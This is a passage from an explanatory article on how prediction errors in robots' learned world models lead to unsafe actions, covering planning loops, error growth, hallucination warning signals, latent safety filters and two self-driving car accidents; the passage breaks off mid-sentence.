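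The supervisor may sometimes be unable to see what caused an error. Bordes and colleagues note that differences of a few pixels, which people easily miss, can change how well a model does.

However, none of these studies tested whether people can predict a model's mistakes. Participants in the falling-object study predicted what the real object would do. Someone who had watched Cosmos-Predict2.5 leave ten objects hanging in the air would probably expect it to do the same with the eleventh. Mistakes are likely to be hardest to predict when the model is unfamiliar, or when a familiar model is used in a new setting.

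A human check is also more useful when the person and the model make different mistakes, because people can't catch a mistake they would make themselves. Of the *Physion* videos that either majority got wrong, about three quarters were missed by only one, so comparing the two answers would expose most errors. But the supervisor would have to make a separate prediction each time, and a disagreement wouldn't show who was wrong. With accuracies as close as 73% and 74%, the model would be right in about half of the disagreements.

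## How does a wrong prediction become a dangerous action?

A wrong prediction does no physical harm until a robot acts on it, and many never change what the robot does. Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Safe World Models*, call an error decision-critical if it changes the choice between plans in a way that matters for safety, for example by ranking a different plan first. The arm will probably reach for the spoon in the same way if its model gets the colour of the hidden cup wrong, but if the model leaves out the cup, a sweep behind the box may score best.

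### Planning with V-JEPA 2-AC

A robot that plans with a world model tries out actions in the model before it moves. In the experiments with V-JEPA 2-AC, Assran and colleagues gave the robot a picture of the goal, such as the gripper holding a cup. The robot then worked in a loop:

1. The encoder turns the current camera frame and the goal picture into latent states.
2. The planner draws 800 candidate actions at random.
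3. The predictor computes the latent state that would follow each action.
4. The planner scores each action by how close its predicted state is to the goal state.
5. The planner keeps the ten best actions and draws 800 new candidates that resemble them. It does this for ten rounds.
6. The arm carries out the resulting action, the camera takes a new frame, and the loop starts again.

The score for an action a is

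$$E(a) = \lVert P(a;\, s, z) - z_{\text{goal}} \rVert_1$$

where P is the predictor, s the gripper's measured position and z the latent state of the current frame. The score is a distance, so lower is better. Engineers call the search in steps 2 to 5 the cross-entropy method, and the whole loop model predictive control. Many planners compare sequences of several actions but carry out only the first before planning again. Assran and colleagues planned one action at a time because their tasks mostly needed the arm to move closer to the goal picture at every step. They also limited each action to a movement of about 13 cm, since larger ones were relatively unfamiliar to the model.

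The researchers tested the system on robot arms in two laboratories that don't appear in its training data, running each task ten times in each laboratory. They compared it with Octo, which maps camera images directly to actions.

| Task | V-JEPA 2-AC | Octo |
|---|---|---|
| Reach a position | 100% | 100% |
| Grasp a cup | 65% | 15% |
| Grasp a box | 25% | 0% |
| Move while holding a cup | 75% | 15% |
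| Move while holding a box | 75% | 70% |
| Pick up and place a cup | 80% | 15% |
| Pick up and place a box | 65% | 10% |

For the last two tasks, the robot received three goal pictures in turn: the object in the gripper, the object near its destination, and the object in place. The researchers tried several camera positions before finding one that worked well. The cup was easiest to grasp with one finger inside it, so a small error in the action could make the gripper miss the rim.

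The robot needed 16 seconds to compute each action, enough time for a cup rolling at half a metre a second to travel eight metres. With the video generator Cosmos, it needed four minutes, even with a tenth as many candidates, and never completed a pick-and-place task. Faster computers would shorten the delay, but these trials used objects that stay put until the arm moves them, so they provide little evidence of how the method would cope with a rolling cup or a person's hand.

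### Which robots plan this way?

Other research robots use a similar loop. *BridgeV2W* (2026) applies it to a video model and reports good results on pick-and-place but weaker results on tasks with large rotations. It attributes most of the failures on those tasks to the search for actions, because a gripper that turns around several axes has many more possible movements to compare.

Some robots learn inside a world model and then act without it. *Coupled Local and Global World Models for Efficient First Order RL* (2026) used a world model's predictions to train a policy, a network that maps observations directly to actions, so that a four-legged Go2 robot could push a cube. The researchers also tried planning with the same world model in real time, but this needed at least 16 H200 data-centre processors even after they cut the search to a single round. Researchers also test policies inside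 video models, as Mei and colleagues describe.

An error in the world model can still affect such a robot. If the model predicts that a weak grip will hold a cup, a policy trained in the model may learn to use one, and testing the policy in the same model won't reveal the problem.

Many of the best-known robot systems choose their actions without comparing predicted futures. *Robots Need More Than VLAs & World Models* (Karcini, Mehrban et al., 2026) lists Figure's Helix, Google's Gemini Robotics, NVIDIA's GR00T N1 and Physical Intelligence's π0 as vision-language-action models, which turn images and instructions into movements. The boundary between these models and ones that predict the future isn't sharp. GR00T N1 trains partly on synthetic data, and newer "world-action models" such as DreamZero predict video and actions together.

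A robot can also combine the two approaches. *The Planning Limits of Latent World Models* (Alrasheed, Azam and Akhtar, 2026) tested this in simulated tasks. A version of π0 generated eight action sequences, a world model selected one, and the success rate rose from 65% to 77%. These papers describe designs and don't show how many robots in homes and factories use each one.

### Errors that grow from step to step

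Suppose that each predicted step adds 1 mm of new error to the cup's position and makes the existing error 10% larger. After n steps, the error in millimetres is

$$e_n = \frac{1.1^n - 1}{0.1}$$

This gives about 6 mm after five steps, 16 mm after ten and 165 mm after thirty. If the errors only added up, the total after thirty steps would be 30 mm. If each step made the existing error 10% smaller, the total would never exceed 10 mm. The size of the final error depends heavily on whether the motion enlarges small differences. They shrink when a ball settles in a bowl, but if a ball is rolling towards the corner of a box, a difference of one millimetre can lead to a completely different path.

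The error measured in real models doesn't always grow this fast. Singh (2026), in *The Objective Is the Bottleneck*, ran a released latent model for up to 15 planning steps and compared its error with the error from predicting that nothing moves. The model's error was 6.6% of that baseline after one step, 15.2% after ten and 18.9% after fifteen. The baseline probably grows too, because objects move farther from where they started, so the model's absolute error may have grown faster than these percentages. An average over the whole latent state can also hide a large error about one small object.

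Longer rollouts can help a planner. Alrasheed and colleagues had a simulated arm plan using only its first camera frame and the model's predictions of what followed. The arm succeeded in 23% of episodes with five-step rollouts and 36% with thirty-step rollouts. The five-step rollouts ended too far from the goal for the planner to tell good actions from bad ones.

The same problem appeared when the researchers replaced the learned model with the simulator, which predicts perfectly. With five-step rollouts, success fell from 92% when the target was five steps away to 41% when it was twenty steps away. Some bad actions therefore come from the way a planner scores its options, and a better physics model wouldn't prevent them.

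### Errors that make a plan look good

A plan can get the best score because it is good, or because the model overrates it. Suppose the arm compares 100 paths that would all pass 3 cm from the cup. The model's estimates of this distance are right on average, but have independent, normally distributed errors with a standard deviation of 1 cm. The arm chooses the path with the largest estimated distance. The largest of 100 such errors is about 2.5 cm on average, so the chosen path will seem to clear the cup by about 5.5 cm.

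Decision analysts call this the optimiser's curse. Jia, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Search or Scoring?*, give an approximate formula for the average overestimate with N equally good plans:

$$\text{overestimate} \approx \sigma\sqrt{2 \ln N}$$

Here σ is the standard deviation of the errors. For 100 plans, the formula gives 3.0σ, more than the exact value of 2.5σ. For the 8,000 candidates that V-JEPA 2-AC considers per action, the exact value would be about 3.8σ if their errors were independent. The real figure is probably lower, because later candidates resemble the best earlier ones and so their errors aren't independent. An error shared by every plan doesn't affect which plan ranks first, but it could make a robot with a fixed minimum distance accept a path that is too close.

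To test whether planners fail this way, Jia and colleagues took tasks with a known solution and scored that solution the same way the planner scores its own plans. If the known solution scored better than every plan the planner had tried, the search had missed a good plan. Otherwise, the model had given at least one of those plans a score at least as good as that of a real solution.

In PushT, a simple task where a disc pushes a T-shaped block, 17 of 20 failures came from the search. In Metaworld, a set of simulated arm tasks, all 67 failures of a model called DINO-WM came from the scoring. In one of them, the model predicted that an action would open a door, but the door stayed half open. Success in Metaworld required both the object and the robot's hand to end within 5 cm of their goals. The object missed its goal in about half of the failures, and only the hand did in the rest.

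The researchers then tested the score separately from the predictions by applying it to both the picture that each plan really produced in the simulator and the picture that the model had predicted. The table gives the chance that a successful plan gets a better score than a failed one, where guessing would give 0.5.

| Simulated tasks and model | Score applied to the real outcome | Score applied to the prediction |
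|---|---|---|
| Metaworld, DINO-WM | 0.94 | 0.54 |
| RoboCasa, DINO-WM | 0.89 | 0.55 |
| RoboCasa, V-JEPA 2-AC | 0.97 | 0.38 |

The score works well, so the problem lies in the predictions. V-JEPA 2-AC gave the better score to the plan that failed more often than to the one that succeeded. This result matters less in practice because RoboCasa is a simulated kitchen, while the model was trained on video of real robots. The tasks were also easy. The arm succeeded in 80 of 90 with V-JEPA 2-AC, and would have succeeded in 69 without moving.

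Searching harder doesn't solve this problem. When Jia and colleagues made the search four times larger in Metaworld, DINO-WM's planner found plans with better predicted scores on 108 of 112 tasks, but it succeeded on 43 tasks instead of 45. A second model, JEPA-WM, went from 27 successes to 34, which could be chance. The researchers also stored the numbers in the PushT planner's model less precisely, which made the predictions worse but left the tasks and the search unchanged. At the lowest precision, every failure came from the scoring. This is good evidence that prediction errors cause such failures.

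The calculation with 100 paths assumes that the model is as likely to underrate a plan as to overrate it. Robot world models often predict success too often, perhaps because people mostly record robots doing things correctly. *MiraBench* (Yang, Shen and colleagues, 2026) tested 12 versions of such models on actions that should fail, such as a weak grip or an early release. The versions correctly showed failure in 12.8% to 87.2% of cases. Training one model, DreamDojo, further on a particular humanoid robot raised its rate of completed tasks from 14% to 92% but lowered the share of failures it showed correctly from 48.7% to 23.1%. Other AI models judged most of the models' videos and agreed with people more than 85% of the time.

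In *World Models Dream of Success*, Xu, Hu and colleagues (2026) altered successful demonstrations, carried out the altered versions, and recorded which ones failed. In one set of simulated tasks, the released model Cosmos Policy gave a value above 0.5, which suggests success, to 79% of the failed attempts and 70% of the successful ones. On a harder set, it gave low values to nearly every attempt. Its values could not distinguish success from failure in either set.

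A video model fine-tuned on successful demonstrations showed the same bias in tests with a real robot arm moving a cup. For 27 of 30 failed attempts, its prediction was closer to a recorded success than to the recorded failure. A planner that relied on such a model might choose a weak grip because the prediction wouldn't show the grip failing.

### Actions that lead to unfamiliar situations

A wrong action also changes what the model has to predict next. Suppose the arm clips the cup and sends it rolling. Demonstrations mostly show tasks going well, so the model has probably seen few cups rolling away from a robot. Its next prediction is likely to be worse, and the action based on it may take the scene even further from the training data. This cycle requires the robot to act, whereas errors within a single rollout can grow while the robot stands still.

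Jia and colleagues found that predictions are more reliable near familiar behaviour. They started some searches from recorded actions that had begun and ended with the robot's hand in similar positions. The resulting plans had about the same predicted scores as plans from an ordinary search, but DINO-WM's planner succeeded on 88 of 112 tasks, up from 45. Because the robot made only one plan per task, the experiment doesn't show how often one mistake leads to another.

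The cycle can also continue after the task ends. Wang and colleagues point out that records of a robot's behaviour may become training data for later versions of its model. If those records omit the broken cup, the next model will not learn from the accident.

### What a new camera frame can correct

Replanning from a new frame stops errors from growing over a long rollout. In the example with 10% growth, a robot that looks again every five steps builds up at most about 6 mm of error, as long as the camera shows the cup clearly. Replanning can also make up for an action that is too small. In one reaching test, V-JEPA 2-AC gave its best score to a movement about half as long as the correct one. An arm with this error will still arrive because it can move again from its new position.

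In experiments by Alrasheed and colleagues, letting the planner look again after every step raised its success rate from 23% to 30% with five-step rollouts, and from 36% to 52% with thirty-step rollouts. The short rollouts gained less because a new frame doesn't bring a distant goal within five steps. When the researchers also gave the five-step planner pictures of intermediate goals from an expert's demonstration, it succeeded in 76% of episodes. A robot doing a new task usually won't have such pictures.

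Replanning from each new frame works best when an error is visible, small and reversible. It can't undo what has already happened. It also doesn't remove a model's bias, so a model that overestimates how well a weak grip will hold will probably do so again from the next frame.

A hidden person is a much harder case. Suppose a child ducks behind the table to pick up a toy. The next frame shows the table and no child, as it would if nobody were there. The robot can tell the difference only by using information from earlier frames. If the model's state no longer includes the child, new frames like this one won't restore that information. Every new plan will start from the same error, so planning more often won't help.

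V-JEPA 2-AC's planner is especially vulnerable to this problem because its score depends only on the current frame and the gripper's position. The encoder also processes each frame separately, so it can't use an earlier frame that showed the child. Giving the planner earlier frames might help, but it wouldn't guarantee success. In Xie and Alanwar's tests, V-JEPA 2's original predictor had earlier frames and still lost track of a moving ball within 0.27 seconds.

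When the child's hand reappears, the robot may have too little time to respond. If the hand comes into view 30 cm from the gripper and moves towards it at one metre a second, it reaches the gripper in 0.3 seconds. A camera that takes four frames a second may record only one frame in that time. The arm in Assran and colleagues' experiments also finished each action before it accepted a new one. Wang and colleagues describe a similar hypothetical case, in which a robot loses track of a hidden obstacle, chooses a path that looks clear, and can't stop in time.

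### Three accidents at the table

This section returns to the opening example, in which the arm reaches for the spoon. The three accidents below are invented, but each starts with a type of error that researchers have found in video prediction models.

Suppose a robot is reaching for a spoon, and a cup has rolled behind a box and stopped near the edge of the table. The robot's model makes a permanence error and drops the hidden cup from its state. The planner compares a long path over the box with a short sweep behind it. The model predicts that both would bring the gripper to the spoon, but only the sweep gets close enough within the step limit, so it scores better. The arm hits the cup, which falls and breaks beside the person sitting there.

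A perfect prediction might not have prevented this accident. V-JEPA 2-AC's score measures only how closely the result matches the goal picture. If the box hides the cup in that picture too, the cup can fall off the far side of the table without making the score worse. The robot would need a separate rule against hitting things, and applying that rule would still require the cup's location.

The arm now fills a new cup from a jug of hot coffee. The cup is 8 cm wide, with 5 cm of room below the rim, so it can hold about 250 ml more. The planner evaluates pouring 300 ml, which would raise the level by 6 cm. The model makes a conservation error. It doesn't keep the volume constant and predicts a rise of only 4 cm, so the plan looks safe. When the arm pours, about 50 ml runs over the rim and onto the hand of the person holding the cup. The robot could detect the problem from a new frame during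 pouring if the camera can see the level, but it can't undo a spill.

**A collision error.** The full cup has a mass of 0.4 kg and is now in the arm's way. The arm gives it a push, and it slides into an empty glass at half a metre a second. The glass has a mass of 0.1 kg and stands 6 cm from the edge. If the coefficient of restitution is 0.5, the collision equations give the glass a speed of 0.6 metres a second. A model that treats the two objects as equally heavy would predict 0.375. An object that starts sliding at speed v and has a coefficient of friction μ with the table stops after a distance of

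$$d = \frac{v^2}{2\mu g}$$

where g is gravity. With μ at 0.2, the model predicts that the glass will stop after 3.6 cm, but it would really need 9.2 cm. It therefore slides off the table. The predicted speed was about 38% too low, but the predicted distance was about 61% too short, because the distance depends on the square of the speed. A camera can't measure the masses directly, so the robot may have no sign of the mistake until the glass is moving.

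### Two real accidents with self-driving cars

Official investigations have traced similar chains of events in the two real cars described below, though neither planned with a learned world model of the kind discussed here. The cases show how a machine can act on a wrong account of its surroundings, but not how often learned world models would cause such accidents.

On 18 March 2018, an Uber test car in Tempe, Arizona, hit and killed Elaine Herzberg as she pushed a bicycle across a road. According to the US National Transportation Safety Board's 2019 accident report, the car's sensors first detected her 5.6 seconds before impact. The software changed its classification of her several times between a vehicle, a bicycle and an unknown object. After each change, it stopped using her earlier positions to predict where she would go. Without that history, it treated an unknown object as stationary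 and generally predicted that a vehicle or bicycle would continue along its lane. It therefore failed to predict that she would cross the car's path.

With 1.2 seconds left, the software detected the danger, but its design delayed emergency braking for one second in case the alarm was false. The car hit Herzberg at about 39 miles (63 kilometres) an hour. The board named the probable cause as the safety driver's failure to watch the road while she looked at her phone, and listed Uber's inadequate safety procedures among the contributing factors. The sensors kept supplying new observations of Herzberg until the impact, but these couldn't make up for the discarded history. Similarly, new camera frames can't restore a hidden child to a model that has dropped her.

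The second accident involved a driverless Cruise car in San Francisco on 2 October 2023. A car with a human driver hit a pedestrian and threw her into the Cruise car's path. The Cruise car braked but hit her as well. In its recall report to the US National Highway Traffic Safety Administration that November, Cruise said that the software had wrongly identified the collision as a side impact and therefore made the car pull over instead of staying where it was. The California Department of Motor Vehicles said in its order suspending Cruise's permits that the car moved about 20 feet (6 metres) and reached 7 miles (11 kilometres) an hour with the woman underneath.

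Pulling over can be a reasonable response to a side impact because it clears the road. It was dangerous here because the software had misidentified the collision and didn't account for the person under the car. The car could still have stopped at that point, so identifying the first impact correctly could have prevented the dragging.

The 2025 and 2026 studies described above report missed grasps, misplaced hands and other failed tasks by robots that plan with learned world models, but no injuries. This doesn't show that the robots are safe around people, because the trials took place in laboratories and simulators. Wang and colleagues note that few studies trace a prediction through to its physical consequences. Their survey also covers errors caused by attackers, for example by altering training data or what a robot's sensors detect.

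Investigators could reconstruct the Tempe accident because the car had recorded how it classified Herzberg and what path it predicted for her. A robot with a latent world model would need to record the plans it compared, their scores and the latent states they were based on. Even then, investigators might need a probe to find out whether a cup or a child was missing from those states.

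## Can a robot notice that its world model is wrong in time?

Stored latent states can help investigators after an accident, but to prevent an accident, the robot needs a warning while it can still change what it does. The warning can come from the model itself before the robot moves, or from comparing the model's prediction with the next camera frame.

### Warning signals inside the model

Hansen and Wang (2026), in *Hallucination in World Models is Predictable and Preventable*, looked for warning signs inside the model. They distinguish three kinds of hallucination:

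- **Perceptual:** the model gets the current picture wrong before it predicts anything. Given an unfamiliar maze, it may put the player in the right place but draw the walls of a maze from its training data.
- **Action-marginalised:** the model predicts nearly the same future whatever the action, so a planner can't use it to compare actions.
- **Scene-diverging:** something impossible happens during a rollout. In the game Pong, for example, the ball jumps back into play after a point.

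Hansen and Wang also propose three signals that need no labels or further training. The first is the distance between a predicted latent state and the state obtained by decoding it into a picture and encoding that picture again. The model builds each prediction over several denoising steps, and the second signal is how much the prediction is still changing in the later steps. The third is the spread between predictions that start from different random noise but share the same history and action. Busy scenes raise all three, so Hansen and Wang divide each signal by the amount of motion in the scene.

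To test the signals, the researchers built MMBench2, a dataset of 427 hours of video from 210 simulated tasks, including robot arms, walking figures and arcade games. They trained a 350-million-parameter world model on 200 of the tasks and set aside the other ten for later tests. On about 9,000 new sequences from the 200 training tasks, each signal had an absolute rank correlation of about 0.80 with rollout quality.

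They also tested how well each signal separates failures from successes. The table gives each signal's AUROC, which is the chance that a failure gets a higher warning score than a success. Guessing would give 0.5.

| Warning score | Model ignores the action | Rollout no better than repeating the last frame |
|---|---|---|
| Change after decoding and re-encoding | 0.887 | 0.919 |
| Change during late denoising steps | 0.868 | 0.939 |
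| Spread between random starts | 0.873 | 0.934 |
| Amount of motion alone | 0.803 | 0.927 |
| Nearest-neighbour distance | 0.814 | 0.731 |
| Number of training frames | 0.596 | 0.534 |

The amount of motion alone predicts the second kind of failure about as well as the three signals do. Repeating the last frame is hard to beat as a prediction when little moves, and dividing by motion makes the signals larger in those scenes. Some of the signals' success may therefore come from detecting still scenes. The figures also seem to compare whole tasks, since the number of training frames is fixed for each task. A robot needs to detect when its model goes wrong within a task, which is probably harder.

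Hansen and Wang conclude that hallucination is mainly a data coverage problem. In maps of four tasks, the first signal was highest in places that rarely appeared in the training data. But the number of training frames hardly predicts failure, so if coverage is the cause, the variety of situations probably matters more than the amount of video.

The signals can also help choose new training data. On the ten tasks the model hadn't seen, a planner using it scored 0.276 on a scale from 0 to 1, compared with 0.118 for random actions. The researchers then collected 50 trajectories per task by steering towards situations with a high warning score. Further training on these raised the planner's score to 0.325. Training instead on 50 trajectories from an expert program or a human player raised it from 0.276 to 0.362, while training on 50 trajectories of random actions lowered it to 0.228. The planner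 ran only three episodes per task, so the smaller differences could be chance, and all the tasks were simulated.

### When the whole ensemble is wrong

Ensemble disagreement is an older warning signal. Networks that start from different random values usually end up with similar predictions where they had plenty of training data, and different ones where they had little. Seo, Nakamura and Bajcsy (2025), in *Uncertainty-aware Latent Safety Filters for Avoiding Out-of-Distribution Failures*, measure the disagreement u as

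$$u = H(\text{average of all predictions}) - \text{average of } H(\text{each prediction})$$

where each prediction is a range of possible next states with probabilities, and H, the entropy, measures how spread out that range is. If every network predicts the same wide range, the two terms are equal and u is zero. The outcome is uncertain, but the networks agree about how uncertain it is. If each network confidently predicts a different outcome, u is high.

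Networks trained on the same data can share the same error. Suppose a car moves 5 cm per step in every training video, but then drives onto a slippery patch where it moves 7.5 cm per step. If five networks all predict 5 cm, they agree with each other, but each is wrong by 2.5 cm.

Cao and Bansal (2026) ran such a test with a simulated car in *When World Models Lie*. They trained a world model on 1,500 drives, then added a slippery zone that made the car 1.5 times as fast. Disagreement was about the same inside and outside the zone and stayed below the alarm threshold until the car hit an obstacle.

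Disagreement can also fall during a long rollout while the error grows. Berger, Frauenknecht and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Biased Dreams* with a widely used type of latent model on four simulated movement tasks. They started 50-step rollouts from familiar and unfamiliar states and ran the same actions in the simulator to find the true positions. In rollouts from unfamiliar states, the disagreement between five networks started high but soon dropped to the level seen in rollouts from familiar states, even as the predicted positions kept moving away from the true ones.

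The researchers think that the rollouts drift towards states that were common in training. The networks make similar predictions from those states, but the simulated body is in a different state. The model also overestimated the reward, perhaps because the task was often going well in the states that were common in training. The evidence for the drift comes mostly from inspecting plots of the latent states. By contrast, models that predict measured positions instead of working from images tend to become unstable in unfamiliar situations, which makes the networks disagree more and so gives a warning.

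Seo and colleagues describe an extreme case in which a simulated car drove into an area missing from the training data, and the world model predicted that the car would jump to a safe place. The predicted state was ordinary, so checking it alone would find nothing wrong. They therefore check the state and the action together. In one test, a filter that measured only the familiarity of the states detected 56% of the unsafe situations. Including the action raised this to 87%, and using ensemble disagreement raised it to 95%.

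### How a latent safety filter works

A robot also needs to know what to do about a warning. Nakamura, Peters and Bajcsy (2025), in *Generalizing Safety Beyond Collision-Avoidance via Latent-Space Reachability Analysis*, built a filter, later called LatentSafe, that can take over from the robot's usual policy. One of their test tasks was to lift an open bag of sweets without spilling them. If the arm pulls too fast, a spill can become unavoidable before any sweets fall out. The filter has three parts:

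1. **The failure set.** A classifier learns from pictures labelled safe or unsafe. It gives each latent state z a margin ℓ(z), which is negative if the sweets have spilled.
2. **The safety value.** This is the lowest margin that the robot will reach from a given state if it does its best to avoid failure. A negative value means that, according to the world model, failure can no longer be avoided.
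3. **The switching rule.** If the state predicted to follow an action has a safety value above a small threshold, the robot carries out that action. Otherwise, a fallback policy takes over and chooses the action with the highest safety value.

The safety value V follows the equation

$$V(z) = \min\left\{\ell(z),\; \max_a V(z')\right\}$$

where z′ is the state that the world model predicts after action a.

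Suppose the current margin is 0.5. The usual policy proposes a fast pull, which leads to a state with a safety value of −0.2. Slowing down leads to a state with a value of 0.3. The current safety value is 0.3, because the robot can still choose to slow down. The filter blocks the fast pull because −0.2 is below its threshold of 0.1.

Now suppose the world model wrongly predicts that the sweets will stay in the bag during a fast pull, so the safety value after the pull becomes 0.4 and the filter allows the pull. The classifier might recognise spilled sweets perfectly, but the model never predicts a spill. The error also spreads to earlier states, because each state's safety value depends on the values of the states that can follow it. The fallback policy is trained inside the same model, so it may not learn to prevent the spill either.

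The filter still helps when the model is good enough. Nakamura and colleagues report 63.6% fewer safety failures with it than with a policy trained to imitate demonstrations. But they caution that the robot is guaranteed to avoid failure only in its own representation of the world. *Measuring the Conservatism of Latent Safety Filters for World Models* (2026) likewise notes that a proof of safety in the latent space doesn't automatically hold in reality. *AnySafe* (2025), a later variant of the filter, lets a user define a new failure at run time with a picture, but it still relies on the world model to predict what would lead to that failure.

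### Two filters that allow for model error

Seo and colleagues built a filter called UNISafe, which treats high ensemble disagreement as a failure in its own right. The fallback policy therefore steers away from situations that the model hasn't learned to predict, as well as from spills and collisions.

The researchers set the alarm threshold by conformal prediction, which uses past cases to choose a limit that new cases of the same kind will rarely exceed. They measured disagreement on familiar trajectories that the model hadn't trained on, and chose a threshold above most of those measurements. This limits how often the filter raises a false alarm in familiar situations, but not how many dangerous errors it misses.

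In one test, a simulated arm had to pull the middle block out of a stack of three while keeping the top block on the stack. The researchers ran it from 1,000 starting positions:

| Filter | Succeeded | Failed | Ran out of time | Actions replaced |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 58% | 41% | 1% | 0% |
| LatentSafe | 68% | 30% | 1% | 7% |
| UNISafe | 72% | 20% | 8% | 38% |

UNISafe halved the number of failures but replaced more than a third of the policy's actions. The model can also be wrong about situations that its training data covers well, and UNISafe isn't designed to catch these errors.

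*Safe Control using Learned Safety Filters and Adaptive Conformal Inference* (Huriot, Tabbara and Sibai, 2026) presents ACoFi, a filter that adjusts the threshold in its switching rule while the robot runs. ACoFi estimates how safe an action is, then computes a second estimate after the next observation. If the first estimates often turn out too high, the filter becomes more cautious. In two simulated driving tasks, it led to fewer safety violations than a fixed threshold did.

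However, both estimates come from a value function learned from the same world model, so they can agree while both are wrong. When Cao and Bansal ran ACoFi on their slippery car, its error score stayed at zero for several steps after the car sped up, because the second estimate was no lower than the first. The filter therefore did not become more cautious, and the car crashed.

### Comparing the prediction with the next frame

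Cao and Bansal measure the world model's error directly. At each step t, the model predicts a latent state ẑ, and the encoder then computes a latent state z from the new observation. The prediction error is the distance between them:

$$e_t = \lVert z_t - \hat{z}_t \rVert_2$$

Their filter uses this error in five steps:

1. It adds the latest error to a list of past errors.
2. It uses the list to choose a radius, which is larger if recent predictions have been poor.
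3. It predicts the state that would follow the proposed action, and treats every latent state within the radius as possible. This is the uncertainty set.
4. It searches the set for the state with the lowest safety value.
5. It applies the switching rule to that value, instead of to the value of the predicted state.

When the predictions are accurate, the radius is small and the filter rarely intervenes. At the start, when the list has few errors, the filter uses its maximum radius. The researchers set this maximum from recorded trajectories so that the search doesn't reach too far from the prediction.

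To choose the radius, the filter uses adaptive conformal inference, a version of conformal prediction that adjusts as new data arrive. A parameter α sets the share of past errors that may lie outside the radius. If α is 0.2, the radius is roughly the 80th percentile of past errors. After each observation, the filter updates α:

$$\alpha_{t+1} = \alpha_t + \lambda(\alpha_{\text{target}} - \text{miss}_t)$$

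If the latest error exceeded the radius, it counts as a miss, scored 1. Otherwise it is a hit, scored 0. Cao and Bansal used a target of 0.2 and a step size λ of 0.05, so a miss changes α by 0.05 × (0.2 − 1), or −0.04, and a hit changes it by 0.05 × 0.2, or +0.01.

Suppose α is 0.20, the radius is 1.0 and the latest error is 1.4. The error exceeds the radius, so it counts as a miss. α falls to 0.16, and the next radius is roughly the 84th percentile of past errors, say 1.2. The state predicted to follow the proposed action has a safety value of 0.3, which is above the threshold of 0.2, so LatentSafe would allow the action. But the lowest safety value within 1.2 of the predicted state is 0.1, which is below the threshold, so the new filter switches to the fallback policy.

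Four hits would bring α back to 0.20. One miss for every four hits therefore keeps α steady, which matches the rule's 20% target for the miss rate. Five misses in a row, which take a third of a second at 15 steps a second, would bring α to zero and the radius to its maximum, if it wasn't already there.

### Tests on a simulated and a real arm

The prediction error rose as soon as the car entered the slippery zone. The radius of the set grew, the lowest safety value in it fell, and the fallback policy steered the car past the obstacle.

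Cao and Bansal then tested a simulated arm that had to put a globe on a shelf without knocking over a vase. With the model's ordinary errors, their filter had the fewest failures and about the same success rate as the other methods. When they made the model worse by delaying its observations or changing how much time each predicted step covered, their filter had the highest success rate and far fewer failures than LatentSafe or ACoFi.

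UNISafe had even fewer failures under these changes, but it often left the task unfinished. It kept classifying the scene as unfamiliar and handing control to the fallback policy, so the arm stalled. The researchers think disagreement is more common in such a complex scene. Their own filter also left more tasks unfinished than before, partly because the usual policy had never learned to continue after an interruption. Stalling is usually better than breaking something, but it makes a robot much less useful if it happens often.

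In the hardware test, a robot arm had to throw a tomato into a bin with a dustpan. Cao and Bansal replayed recorded throws and let each filter intervene. They tested four filters under three conditions, using 20 throws that had landed in the bin and 20 that had missed for each combination, for a total of 480 runs.

| Condition | What changed | Failed throws that the filters prevented |
|---|---|---|
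| Ordinary | Nothing | Many with every filter |
| Forceful throw | The arm suddenly jerked the tomato out of the pan | Many with the new filter and UNISafe, few with LatentSafe or ACoFi |
| Delayed observations | The model received each observation ten steps late | Most with the new filter; the next best prevented half as many |

An ensemble can fail to flag delayed observations as unusual, which may be why UNISafe did worse in that condition. UNISafe didn't stall on the real arm, but those runs couldn't have shown stalling because the arm followed a recorded sequence of actions. In the simulation, the policy reacted to each new situation the filter created. Each result also comes from only 20 throws.

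The new filter took about 40 milliseconds per step, roughly twice as long as the others. That was fast enough for an arm running at 15 steps a second, which allows 67 milliseconds per step, but the filter needed a powerful graphics processor.

### What the guarantee covers

Cao and Bansal prove a limit on how often the prediction error exceeds the radius. Over T steps, the share of misses is at most

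$$\alpha_{\text{target}} + \alpha_{\text{traj}} + \frac{0.8 + 0.05}{0.05\,T} = 0.2 + 0.25 + \frac{17}{T}$$

with a probability of at least 75%. These are the values for the real arm. The 0.25 allows for errors larger than the maximum radius, and the last term allows for the time that the filter needs to adapt.

For a run of 30 steps, or two seconds, the limit is more than 100%, so it rules nothing out. It falls to 62% after 100 steps, or about seven seconds, but never drops below 45%, however long the run. The stricter settings for the simulated arm give a limit of 30% plus 17/T for a run of T steps, which holds with a probability of at least 95%. For very short runs, the 17/T term pushes this limit above 100% too.

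None of these figures is an upper bound on the accident rate. The error can exceed the radius harmlessly while the arm is far from anything fragile, or stay within it for 99 steps and exceed it on the one step when the arm hits the vase. Even if the true state is inside the set, the safety value may be wrong or the fallback policy may fail. Cao and Bansal say that their method doesn't formally guarantee safety.

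The proof also assumes that new runs resemble the recorded ones used to set the maximum radius. The filter can break this assumption, because its interventions may lead to situations missing from those recordings. Huriot and colleagues prove a similar long-run limit for ACoFi, and describe it as a soft guarantee that doesn't certify the fallback policy as safe.

### When the next frame comes too late or shows nothing

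A filter that reacts only after a prediction fails can't prevent the first failure. This matters little if the error grows gradually, as it did for the slippery car, but it matters much more in a sudden collision. In the earlier example of the full cup and the empty glass, the glass reaches the edge of the table about 0.13 seconds after the collision. A camera that takes 15 frames a second records one or two frames in that time. The first may reveal the error, but the arm would have to catch the glass almost immediately.

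A model's mistake about a hidden object may not show up at all. If the model no longer represents the child behind the table, as in the earlier example, it predicts an empty scene, and the next frame also looks empty. The prediction error is small, so the filter still treats the prediction as reliable. In Cao and Bansal's system, the encoder computes the current state from both the new frame and the model's prediction. A mistake about a hidden object could therefore carry over into the state that the filter uses to check the prediction. The prediction error would become large only when the child's hand reappeared.

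A camera can miss physical properties as well as objects. Kim, Nakamura and Bajcsy (2025), in *How Well Do Latent World Models Understand Partially Observable Safety Constraints?*, tested a real arm on two cooking tasks. In the first, the arm held a pan of wax on a hotplate and had to lift it before the wax exceeded 72°C. An ordinary colour camera can't measure temperature, although its images sometimes show that wax has melted. The researchers call this an estimation gap, because the observations don't show whether the situation is already unsafe.

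The safety filter lifted the pan in all 20 trials when it had both a colour camera and a thermal camera. With only the colour camera, it failed to lift the pan in 85% of trials. The colour-only filter often intervened before the wax was too hot, but its fallback policy hadn't learned that lifting the pan would help.

A simple accuracy score would have hidden much of this problem. A probe on the colour images could tell whether the wax was too hot 87% of the time, which sounds good, but most of the images were safe. Kim and colleagues therefore estimated how much of the uncertainty about safety each kind of image removes:

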